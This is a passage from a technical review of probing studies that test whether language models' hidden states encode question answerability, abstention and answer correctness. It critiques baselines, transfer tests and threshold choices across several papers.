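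The NQ scores make the probe look better than it is, because 69% of the NQ test questions are unanswerable. If the probe was equally accurate on answerable and unanswerable questions, an F1 of 86.1 means it classified about 82% of each correctly, which is still far better than guessing.

As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the same classifier on the model's first layer, the embedding, where it scored between 15 and 48. This baseline is easy to beat because the embedding of a single token contains none of the words of the question or the passage, so it can't show how well those words alone would predict the label. A classifier that counted how many of the question's words appear in the passage would have been a harder baseline to beat.

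The same problem affects their transfer result. When they trained a probe on one collection and tested it on another, its F1 fell but stayed well above the embedding baseline. Flagging every question also beats that baseline on all three collections, so the comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion that the probes largely detect abstract answerability rather than shallow features of one data set.

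### Reading the reply before it appears

The read-out position is a bigger difficulty. A language model computes the probabilities of its next token from the last layer's hidden state. Apart from a rescaling step, each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector u, and its score is the dot product u·h. The gap between the score for "un", which might begin "unanswerable", and the score for "The", which might begin an answer, is therefore

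(u_un − u_The)·h

This has the same form as a linear probe. A logistic regression on the last layer could therefore succeed just by detecting how likely the model is to begin a refusal. With the hint, that would be enough to explain the probe's accuracy, because Flan-T5's replies alone identified unanswerable SQuAD questions slightly better than the probe did.

The regular prompt gives a better test because the models rarely declined under it. Adding the hint raised the F1 of the replies by 37 to 80 points, but it changed the probe's F1 by 1.1 points or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where its F1 rose from 75.5 to 84.9. A probe that could only recognise a refusal would have improved far more.

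The probe might still be detecting a refusal that was almost the model's top reply. Slobodkin and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable replies instead of one, and checked whether any of them was a refusal. The more replies they kept, the more often they found a refusal for an unanswerable question, although the top reply hardly changed. They took this as evidence that the models encode their inability to answer. It also suggests that refusals had become more probable without becoming the top reply, and a last-layer probe could read that probability directly.

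Their plots of the hidden states are ambiguous in the same way. In them, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it declined. A graded representation of answerability would produce that pattern, but so would a graded tendency to decline.

They also used LEACE, the erasure method described above, to remove answerability from Flan-UL2's last layer as it generated the first token. On SQuAD, with the regular prompt, the F1 of the replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact matches on answerable questions fell less, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so erasure affected refusals more than ordinary answers. But removing a last-layer direction that raises the score of refusal tokens will reduce refusals even if that direction carries no information about the passage.

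### Choosing a direction by its effect on abstention

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found their direction in the middle layers instead. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same three collections and on RepLiQA, whose questions a model cannot answer from memory because they concern specially written documents that are not on the web. They took 4,000 questions from each collection, half of them unanswerable, and used 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. In every prompt for the probes, they told the model to check whether it could answer the question from the passage and to reply "unanswerable" if it could not.

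Chat models place a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Their method takes the difference between the mean activations for unanswerable and answerable questions at each layer and each of these token positions, which gives many candidate directions.

They then added each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position while the model processed the validation questions, and measured how likely the reply was to begin with "un":

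steering score = average of log[p_un / (1 − p_un)]

Here p_un is the probability of the token "un". They kept the candidate with the highest steering score. For Llama, that candidate was always at layer 16 of 32 and at the last token before the reply. For Gemma, it was at layer 26 or 27 of 48.

To classify a new question, they projected its hidden state onto the chosen direction and called the question unanswerable if the result exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold that brought the true and false positive rates on the validation questions closest to the ideal of 1 and 0.

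They compared this method with the models' replies to an ordinary prompt, their replies to the prompt that permits "unanswerable", and a logistic regression modelled on Slobodkin and colleagues'. GPT-4o mini classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched hand labels on all 50 replies they checked.

### How far the direction transfers

The table shows macro-average F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the answerable and unanswerable classes. On these balanced test sets, giving every question the same label would score 33. The "other" columns average the scores for the 12 pairs in which training and test questions came from different collections.

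| Detector | Llama, same collection | Llama, other | Gemma, same collection | Gemma, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 68.6 |
| Direction, original threshold | 83.7 | 69.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Direction, threshold reset | – | 81.8 | – | 79.2 |

With its original threshold, the direction transferred three to four points better than logistic regression on average. It did better on SQuAD, RepLiQA and NQ but worse on MuSiQue. The larger advantage appeared only after Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using the validation questions of the new collection. (For one Llama direction, their appendix gives lower scores after the reset than their main results do. With the appendix's values, the average would be 79.9 instead of 81.8.)

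The comparison after the reset is uneven because logistic regression kept its old threshold. The two methods may also use different layers, since Slobodkin and colleagues used the last one. The transfer result therefore doesn't clearly show that a difference of means captures answerability better than logistic regression.

Lavi and colleagues also report that, on new collections, recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2 points for logistic regression and 7.4 for the direction. But a detector can have high recall because it flags too many questions as unanswerable. In Llama, the direction derived from SQuAD flagged 97.9% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions and also 83.6% of the answerable ones. Resetting the threshold raised its macro-average F1 on MuSiQue from 48.6 to 77.0.

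That recovery shows that the direction still ranked the MuSiQue questions fairly well. Some feature of the collection, perhaps the length or vocabulary of its passages, had pushed nearly all the scores upwards. Such a shift does no harm within one collection, but the same score can indicate different things in different collections. Someone using the direction on new material would therefore need labelled examples to set the threshold. Comparing the two methods by AUROC would have avoided this problem, but Lavi and colleagues report AUROCs, from 0.86 to 0.99, only for directions tested on the collection they came from.

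Asking the model sometimes worked as well as using a trained direction. When Gemma could reply "unanswerable", its replies scored 80.8 on NQ and 79.2 on MuSiQue, compared with 80.6 and 75.9 for directions trained on those collections. On RepLiQA, however, the direction scored 89.0 and the replies 62.3.

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the direction's errors on SQuAD and NQ by hand. They attributed 53 to the direction itself and 26 to wrong labels. For example, an NQ question about where the ileum is in the body is labeled "unanswerable" even though the passage describes the ileum as the final part of the small intestine. Automatically swapping paragraphs makes such mistakes likely, so even a perfect answerability detector would score below 100 on NQ.

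The directions also transferred to some questions without passages. After the threshold was reset again, their F1 scores were 71 to 79 on SelfAware, which includes questions about opinion and unsettled science, but only 59 to 62 on CREPE, whose questions rest on false assumptions. Lavi and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction at a fixed layer and position may miss more complex patterns, though adding a second direction from another layer and position barely helped.

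### Answerability or a disposition to abstain

Lavi and colleagues select the direction by how strongly it makes the model reply "unanswerable", so they may have found a disposition to abstain rather than a representation of answerability. Their first step, which computes every candidate as a difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, protects only partly against this because abstention also correlates with the label. Under their prompt, Llama declined 57% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions and only a small share of the answerable ones.

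The difference of means can therefore mix abstention with answerability, just as it mixed hedging with uncertainty in the earlier toy example. Choosing the layer and position where this direction is most effective at producing "un" then favours places where its abstention component strongly influences the output.

The effect of adding the direction doesn't show whether it represents answerability or abstention. At the highest strength tested, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When the direction was subtracted at the same strength, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%. If the direction represents answerability, adding it could lead the model to process a passage that contains the answer as though it didn't, and the model would then abstain. Adding a direction that represents abstention would produce the same replies directly, without changing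 how the model processes the passage.

Comparing questions that received the same kind of reply is more informative. Lavi and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their figures bound the result. Llama answered 58.1% of the unanswerable RepLiQA questions, although it was allowed to decline. The direction missed 3.9% of all unanswerable questions. Even if every miss fell among the questions Llama answered, the direction still flagged at least 93% of those, compared with about 3% of answerable questions. It must therefore capture something beyond the model's final choice of whether to answer.

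On SQuAD, the same calculation gives a weaker result. The direction flagged at least 54% of the unanswerable questions that Llama answered, compared with about 15% of answerable ones. On MuSiQue, Llama declined to answer so many unanswerable questions that the calculation gives no useful bound.

Even with these figures, refusing may have been a close second to answering. The probability of "un" might be 0.2 for a typical unanswerable question and 0.001 for an answerable one. The model would usually answer both, but ranking questions by that probability would separate them very well. The prompt baselines discard this information because they reduce each reply to "answered" or "abstained". A fairer comparison would be between the probe's AUROC and that of p_un, without any direction added.

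Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, offer some evidence that recognising an impossible question and declining to answer it are separate inside a model. They studied mathematics and code prompts with no valid answer, such as computing cot(−540°), in models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A single direction separated these prompts from answerable ones, but it was misaligned with the pathways behind safety refusals. They attribute the models' failure to abstain to this misalignment. The result makes an answerability signal separate from refusal more plausible. However, a safety refusal may work differently from a reply of "unanswerable" that the prompt invites, and the study tested impossible problems rather than passages with a missing fact.

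### Probes and features without an invitation to abstain

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary linear probes with sparse autoencoder features for predicting whether a question is answerable. Both used Gemma 2's hidden state at the last token of a prompt that did not mention abstaining. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a long list of numbers called features, only a few of which are nonzero at once. For each of about 131,000 features, the researchers fitted a slope and an offset to predict answerability from that feature alone, then kept the features that predicted it best.

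After training on 2,000 SQuAD questions, the linear probe at layer 31 was about 90% accurate on held-out SQuAD questions, and the best single feature was about 80% accurate. A probe can therefore detect a missing answer even when no instruction tells the model to give a particular reply in that case. This makes the abstention explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an instruction-tuned model may have learned to point out missing information unprompted.

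Transfer was much less regular. Heindrich and colleagues tested the SQuAD-trained probe and features on four other sets of questions:

| Test | What makes a question unanswerable | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | A short passage lacks the fact requested | A few features matched the linear probe |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question comes with a passage from a similar example | The features did badly |
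| Equations | The final equation contains a variable with no given value | The probe and several features did well |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of a person with an invented name | Some features did well, the probe badly |

The probe's transfer also varied with the random sample of SQuAD questions used to train it, even though probes from different samples had very similar weights. Five rewordings of the prompt made little difference within SQuAD, so prompt wording was not the cause, at least there. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make transfer considerably worse, and combining several features didn't improve on the best single one.

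When Heindrich and colleagues searched on each data set separately, they always found at least one feature that was over 80% accurate on it, though usually not one that the SQuAD search had picked. They conclude that good answerability features exist but that the standard search fails to find ones that generalise.

A less favourable reading is that "unanswerable" covers several unrelated properties. One feature could classify the equations by detecting a letter that had not appeared before, another could classify the celebrity questions by detecting a familiar name, and a third could classify BoolQ questions by detecting a passage on the wrong topic. Each could exceed 80% on its own data set even if the model had no general representation of answerability.

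This could also help explain why Lavi and colleagues' directions transferred more evenly. All four of their collections pair a question with a passage, and they prompt the model to give the same reply whenever the answer is missing. A direction that tracked the tendency to give that reply would transfer between collections even if the model detected the missing answer differently in each. Repeating their transfer tests with a prompt that never mentions abstaining would show how much of the transfer depends on the instruction.

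## Unanswerable questions that their wording gives away

A question can be unanswerable because a passage lacks the answer, because a maths problem leaves out a quantity, or because nobody knows the answer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on all of these kinds to find out whether a model represents them in the same way. They found that for questions nobody can answer, a classifier can predict the label almost perfectly from the words alone, which makes it very hard to tell what a probe has learned.

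### Six data sets and three reasons for having no answer

| Why there is no answer | Data sets | Where the unanswerable questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| The maths problem lacks information | SUM, UMWP | Small changes to answerable problems |
| The passage lacks the answer | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue | New questions about the same paragraph (SQuAD) or a swapped paragraph (MuSiQue) |
| Nobody knows the answer | SelfAware, KUQ | Web forums and crowd workers |

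The grouping is approximate. *When Not to Answer* (2024) lists five reasons UMWP's problems are unanswerable, including unrealistic conditions and unrelated objects as well as missing information.

Kamiński and colleagues took 600 questions from each data set (568 from SUM), half of them unanswerable, and ran them through six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They fitted a logistic regression probe to the hidden state at the last prompt token. For tests within a data set, they used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the questions after training on the rest. For tests across data sets, they froze the probe and its input scaling.

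They also committed a decision rule to version control before each main analysis. In several cases the first results came within minutes of the commit, and they amended one rule before running its analysis. They describe the log as their own record of the order of events, not as independent registration.

The probes did very well within each data set, with an AUROC that averaged between 0.94 and 0.98 over the data sets, depending on the model.

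### Two sources, two ways of writing

Yin, Sun and colleagues built the SelfAware dataset for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" They took the 2,337 answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which are existing collections of factual questions.

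Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues built KUQ in much the same way in *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023). Crowd workers wrote 3,437 unanswerable questions, such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?", and 3,447 answerable ones came from the same three collections. Kamiński and colleagues used only KUQ's questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and hypothetical events, leaving out its ambiguous questions and those with false assumptions.

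Both teams tried to match the two halves by using SimCSE, a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, to pick the answerable questions closest to the unanswerable ones. This can match the topic, but the wording still differs. A Quora question about space travel might begin "Would you rather", while a quiz question on the same topic asks for a name or a date.

A classifier using only weighted word counts reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. When Kamiński and colleagues trained it on one and tested it on the other, it still scored 0.89 to 0.91. They had added KUQ to check the SelfAware result, but they acknowledge that it was built the same way and has the same flaw. A probe that had learned only to recognise quiz questions would transfer very well between the two, which would look like evidence of a general signal. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this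 problem either, for the reason given earlier, and the scores with shuffled labels were close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.52.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, raise the more basic objection that SelfAware's labels depend only on the question. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled "unanswerable" however much or little the model knows about mountains. Predicting the label therefore tests reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

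The answerable half has the opposite problem, because the model often can't answer those questions. In Yin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 correctly answered only 43% of a small sample of the answerable questions. A probe that tracked what a model knows would flag many of these questions, and its AUROC against SelfAware's labels would probably be well below the figure of about 0.995 that Kamiński and colleagues' probes reached.

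SelfAware is still used to test abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only how often a model refuses the dataset's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

### Minimal pairs and a score below chance

In the other data sets, the wording reveals less about whether a question is answerable. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions saw answerable ones about the same paragraph, which encouraged them to write in a similar style. SUM and MuSiQue match the two kinds of question more closely by using minimal pairs. Each answerable SUM problem has a slightly edited, unanswerable version, and each MuSiQue question appears as both answerable and unanswerable, with one paragraph swapped.

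On these pairs the word-count classifier scored 0.48 for MuSiQue, which is close to guessing, and 0.24 for SUM, which means it ranked about three quarters of the comparisons the wrong way round. Kamiński and colleagues don't explain the low SUM score. The likely cause is how they split the data. They balanced each fold by label but don't mention keeping the two halves of a pair in the same fold.

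Take these two problems:

- Answerable: "A baker sells 40 loaves at $3 each. How much money does he take?"
- Unanswerable: "A baker sells some loaves at $3 each. How much money does he take?"

If the halves of a pair are assigned to folds independently, a test problem has its twin in the training data about four times in five. If that twin is the answerable version, the classifier learns to associate words like "baker" and "loaves" with answerable problems, and those words then push the unanswerable version's score the wrong way. A classifier that relied only on such words, and scored at chance when the twin was missing, would have an AUROC of about 0.02. Real cues such as "some" would raise that figure, so 0.24 could easily reflect a mixture of the two effects.

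A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the words carry no information about the label. Testing that would require keeping each pair in a single fold, so that the classifier could learn from "some" but not from "baker". The split also exaggerates the probe's advantage over word counts. Kamiński and colleagues report that the probe beat word counts by 44 to 72 AUROC points on the maths and passage data. A gap of 72 points requires a baseline score of 0.28 or less, so at least 22 of those points come from the baseline scoring below chance.

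The probe's own high scores on these pairs are still good evidence that it picked up something that differs within a pair. The two questions in a pair probably have similar hidden states, so a probe that relied on topic would have suffered from the split in the same way. The difference it picked up could be the missing information or a trace of the editing, such as a vague word where a number used to be.

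### Transfer between kinds of question

A trace of the editing could help a probe transfer between two data sets only if it appeared in both. Probes trained on one maths set and tested on the other scored 0.77 to 0.97 across the six models, and the same test with the two passage sets gave scores of 0.77 to 0.90.

Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. This could mean that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "information is missing", and the results under Kamiński and colleagues' first decision rule supported that reading. Under this rule, representations were dissociated if the average AUROC across data sets was 0.65 or less, or if it was at least 0.20 below the average within data sets. Four of the six models met the rule, all through the second condition, since no model's average across data sets was as low as 0.65. All six met it when the researchers chose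 the layer using only the training data set.

But a probe that had learned genre would also fail on SUM, because both halves of a SUM pair belong to the same genre. The failure could therefore reflect the data rather than the model.

Even when a probe ranks new questions well, its threshold may not carry over. Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on the other kinds of question to decide when a model should abstain. For the two models they analysed in detail, the probe flagged 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD questions, although its ranking within each data set usually beat chance. Across four models, this system raised the share of correct behaviour by 0.15 to 0.21 over ordinary generation, but a one-line instruction to abstain did better still, by 0.05 to 0.09. Thresholds for Lavi and colleagues' passage directions also failed to carry over well.

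### Removing what the words predict

To separate genre from answerability, Kamiński and colleagues predicted the hidden states from the question's weighted word counts, subtracted the prediction, and trained new probes on what remained. They fitted the prediction on the training folds only.

Within SelfAware, the new probes scored 0.81 to 0.92, down from about 0.995. The hidden states therefore contain information about the label that a linear prediction from word counts misses. On the questions that the word-count classifier got wrong, the hidden states separated the classes better, at 0.98 to 0.99.

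Genre could still explain both figures. Word counts capture genre imperfectly, partly because they treat rare words as unrelated to common ones with the same meaning. A hidden state that encoded only whether a question came from a forum or a quiz would pass both tests if it did so more accurately than word counts can. Residualization can also exaggerate the second figure if researchers compute that figure on the adjusted states. In the earlier toy example, regression widened the gap between flat uncertain answers and hedged certain ones from 1 to 1.6, and those are the answers that a style detector gets wrong.

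The effect on transfer was more surprising:

| Model | SelfAware → SUM, before | SelfAware → SUM, after | SelfAware ↔ KUQ, after | SelfAware → both maths sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
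| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Removing information from the hidden states improved the probe's transfer to SUM in every model, and in three of them it rose from near chance to between 0.77 and 0.80. The toy example suggests why. If the original direction mostly measured genre, its scores on maths problems would vary for reasons unrelated to missing quantities. After the genre part was removed, the score could depend on what the two kinds of question share.

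The last two columns show a test of whether "nobody knows" has its own representation. If it does, a SelfAware probe should transfer better to KUQ than to maths. Kamiński and colleagues had committed to a rule that compared transfer between SelfAware and KUQ after residualization with transfer to maths before it, and all six models passed. As they point out, this comparison is uneven because the wording signal was removed only from the transfer between SelfAware and KUQ. When both were residualized, the two Gemma models failed, three models passed by about 0.02, and only Granite showed a clear difference.

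They conclude that the issue is unresolved and that settling it would take a set of questions with known and unknown answers, matched in wording. The set would need both questions about the future that have known answers, such as the year of the next US presidential election, and ones that don't, such as who will win it. It would also need questions with no known answer that are worded like pub quiz questions.

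### How the layer and the coordinates change the answer

Earlier tests of truthfulness and other concepts found that the choice of layer made almost no difference to scores within a data set, but it matters a great deal for transfer. Kamiński and colleagues used the layer with the best average score within data sets. When they added KUQ and MuSiQue to the original four data sets, that layer changed in three of the six models. Across the six models, scores for transfer between maths and SQuAD ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at the original layers and from 0.38 to 0.94 at the new ones. Granite's KUQ probe scored 0.71 on SUM at the old layer, above the 0.65 threshold, and 0.59 at the new one, below it.

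They also compared the angles between directions, taking each data set's direction to be the difference of means between its unanswerable and answerable questions. In all six models, the SelfAware direction lay further from the maths and passage directions than those two lay from each other, by 5 to 16 degrees.

The angle between two directions, however, depends on the scale of the axes. Suppose the directions for two data sets are (1, 0) and (1, 2), which are 63 degrees apart. If the hidden states vary four times as much along the second axis as along the first, dividing the second entry by four puts both axes on the same scale. The directions become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), which are only 27 degrees apart. This rescaling, called whitening, stops a few highly variable directions from dominating the comparison.

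After whitening, SelfAware was no longer distinct. The gap ranged from −2.4 to +1.4 degrees, and was reliably below zero in three models and reliably above zero in none. Even without whitening, replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue reversed the original gap in both Gemma models. Neither the original nor the whitened coordinates give the true angle, so a claim that a model has separate directions for two properties needs to hold in both.

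### When a conversation becomes answerable

In a conversation, a question can start out unanswerable and become answerable as the user adds details. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 such conversations about maths problems, short programs and sentences to write from data. In one, the user asks how much Maria will raise by selling muffins. She bakes 6 trays of 12, gives away a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each. The user reveals one fact per turn, and the label stays "underspecified" until the user has given all the necessary facts.

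This task used four of the models, and probes trained on the single-question data sets failed at it. In the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on three of the four models. In 74% to 98% of conversations they classified the question as answerable too early, usually by one or two turns. Some signal transferred in the first layer or two, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85, but Kamiński and colleagues attribute part of it to surface features.

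Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored 0.925 to 0.935. However, the label depends heavily on position, because later turns are more likely to be answerable. Using only the turn number divided by the total number of turns, without hidden states, scored 0.934.

Comparing only conversations at the same turn removes part of that advantage. The conversations differ in length, so the same fraction still scored 0.70, 0.88 and 0.86 at the second, third and fourth turns, although the total isn't available to the model in advance. Averaged over those three turns, the probes scored 0.79 to 0.81, and word counts from the user's messages scored 0.79. So the hidden states encode whether the user has said enough, but there is no sign that the probe detects anything a count of the user's words would miss. The text-only baseline is informative here, unlike for SUM, because Kamiński and colleagues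 kept each conversation on one side of the split.

### Four text baselines for refusals and errors

The authors of most probe studies report one text baseline or none. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses four and compares the probe with whichever scores highest. The study covers 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ends. Its labels record what the model did: answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse. The baselines are:

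- weighted counts of the question's words and word pairs
- simple measurements, such as the question's length, the year it mentions and its number of capitals, digits and commas
- those measurements plus the subject (science, history, culture or cinema)
- all of these plus the category, which shows how hard the annotator expected the question to be

The scores below are accuracies in percent for Qwen3-1.7B, so they are not comparable with AUROCs.

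| What the probe predicts | Always guess the larger class | Best text baseline | Probe | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event before or after the cutoff | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

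Nearly every question about a recent event names a year, and the year reveals the label. Without the text baselines, the probe's 36-point gain over guessing in the first row would look like a striking discovery. The gains for correctness are also small. The study uses the best of 29 layers for the probe, and that selection alone produces an average gain of 0.6 points when the labels are random.

All 147 refusals came in reply to questions about events after the cutoff, so a probe could have scored well by detecting a recent year. The last row removes that shortcut and the probe's lead grows, but this doesn't show that the probe detects uncertainty. Its direction comes from the last layer, and the ten tokens it favours most are all forms of "as". Qwen's refusals usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe seems to detect that the model is about to write that phrase. A text baseline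 can't detect this, because the phrase isn't in the question.

The questions also come from templates, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", so near-copies can appear in both the training and test sets. In SUM, the near-copies had opposite labels, which lowered the word-count baseline's score. Here they probably often share a label, which would help the text baselines at least as much as the probe, so the reported gains would, if anything, be too low.

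How much a probe adds also depends on the model. For telling refusals from wrong answers, the gain was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which refused so regularly after the cutoff that the text alone predicted 93.6% of cases. But Llama's probe added more than Qwen's for predicting correctness on two outside collections. It beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. With refusals excluded, Llama's gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points, so its probe was not just detecting questions that the model would decline.

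## Predicting a correct answer, and the difficulty of the question

Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is harder than telling forum questions from quiz questions, because correctness depends on the model as well as the question. But a probe trained on correctness labels can still score well by separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A classifier given only whether each question is easy or hard, and nothing about the model's internal state, has an AUROC of 0.81 on this test.

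### A probe that reads the question before any answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a signal of correctness in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two groups. They trained it on TriviaQA and used a separate 10,000 of its questions to choose the layer. The probe's accuracy levelled off around the middle layers, and 2,560 training questions worked as well as all 48,540.

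They then tested the probe on five other sets of questions. Three came from public tables and asked for the country a city is in, a notable person's year of birth, or the country that won an Olympic event. The fourth had simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. None of the questions were multiple choice, so lucky guesses were rare.

One rival predictor used only the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers, then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether a particular model would answer correctly. They tried logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which can learn nonlinear patterns. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0% to 100%. The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models.

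| Test questions | Probe | Question text, logistic regression | Question text, boosted trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the question text predicted correctness better than the hidden states. Logistic regression on the text beat the probe in five of the six models, and boosted trees beat it in all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. A probe score of 0.78 on TriviaQA is therefore no evidence that the probe detects anything about the model itself. It isn't evidence against that either, because the probe is a plain difference of means, which did much worse in earlier tests than methods that correct for the spread within classes.

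On new kinds of factual question, the order reversed, and the probe beat the better alternative by 0.06 to 0.12 on birth years and by 0.07 to 0.22 on cities. Its lead was less consistent on other questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence did better than the probe on sums (0.91 against 0.84), and question text did better on medals for Qwen (0.62 against 0.59).

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's competence that the question text lacks. Their comparison of the two is the best evidence in the paper for such a signal, but it changes the classifier as well as the input. Boosted trees transferred worse than logistic regression on all three sets of factual questions, probably because the more flexible classifier learned more patterns specific to TriviaQA. The probe is a difference of means, which is less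 flexible than either. Computing a difference of means on the text embeddings too would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the hidden states.

### What reading early rules out

Like any probe on the last prompt token, this one can't use the style or length of the answer, but it can still use the topic and difficulty of the question.

Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, the probe gave its highest scores to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein and its lowest to the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. This ranking could reflect either Mistral's confidence or how famous each person is. A probe that measured fame would also transfer from trivia to questions about birth years and cities, since questions about famous people and places are easier for almost any model. One way to separate confidence from fame would be to test the probe only on questions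 that one model gets right and another gets wrong, because general difficulty cannot explain why the models differ on the same question.

Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt urged them to answer in a set format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, and found that the questions that prompted them scored even lower than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. They take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence. It also means that part of the probe's AUROC may come from detecting questions the model will decline, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on PopQA. Leaving out the "I don't know" replies would show how large that part is.

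On GSM8K the probe scored only 0.50 to 0.60, depending on the model. The models got just 11% to 44% of these problems right. Numbers as such were not the obstacle, since the probe scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums. Nor were the hidden states empty of information. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified its problems with an accuracy of 65% to 67%, compared with 50% for probes trained on TriviaQA. (These accuracies seem to give right and wrong answers equal weight.)

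Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may use separate internal mechanisms to judge recall and mathematical reasoning. Another explanation is that trivia questions are hard when their subject is obscure, whereas the math word problems in GSM8K are hard when they take many steps. A probe that had learned to detect obscurity would therefore fail on GSM8K.

### Adding difficulty to the baseline

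*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests difficulty more directly. It is a preprint by Jan Kirin alone, and its fourth version, dated November 2026, is largely a rewrite that corrects earlier claims. Its results on predicting correctness come from one family of small models. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is not public. Ouro models run their 48 layers four times on every token. Kirin's probe averages the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, separately for three layers on each of the four passes, which gives 3 × 4 × 2,048 = 24,576 numbers per answer.

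The main task consists of logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to judge true, false or unknown. A puzzle's proof depth is the number of rules a solver must apply. Kirin sampled four answers to each puzzle and kept those that stated no conclusion within the first 48 tokens.

On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, measured by the mean and minimum log-probability of the 48 tokens, scored 0.515. The gap of 0.243 looks like strong evidence, although its 95% interval is wide (0.129 to 0.365) because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong. Kirin then tested how well difficulty alone predicted correct answers. Proof depth and prompt length, which describe the puzzle rather than the model, scored 0.686.

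Because that check came after the result, Kirin fixed the analysis in advance and repeated the test on 1,164 new puzzles from the two deepest levels. The new baseline included each puzzle's prompt length, proof depth, correct option, and numbers of variables, facts and rules.

| Predictor, second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
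| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The hidden states now added 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval includes zero depends on how the puzzles are assigned to cross-validation folds, which is arbitrary. When Kirin reassigned them in 31 random orders, the interval excluded zero in 16.

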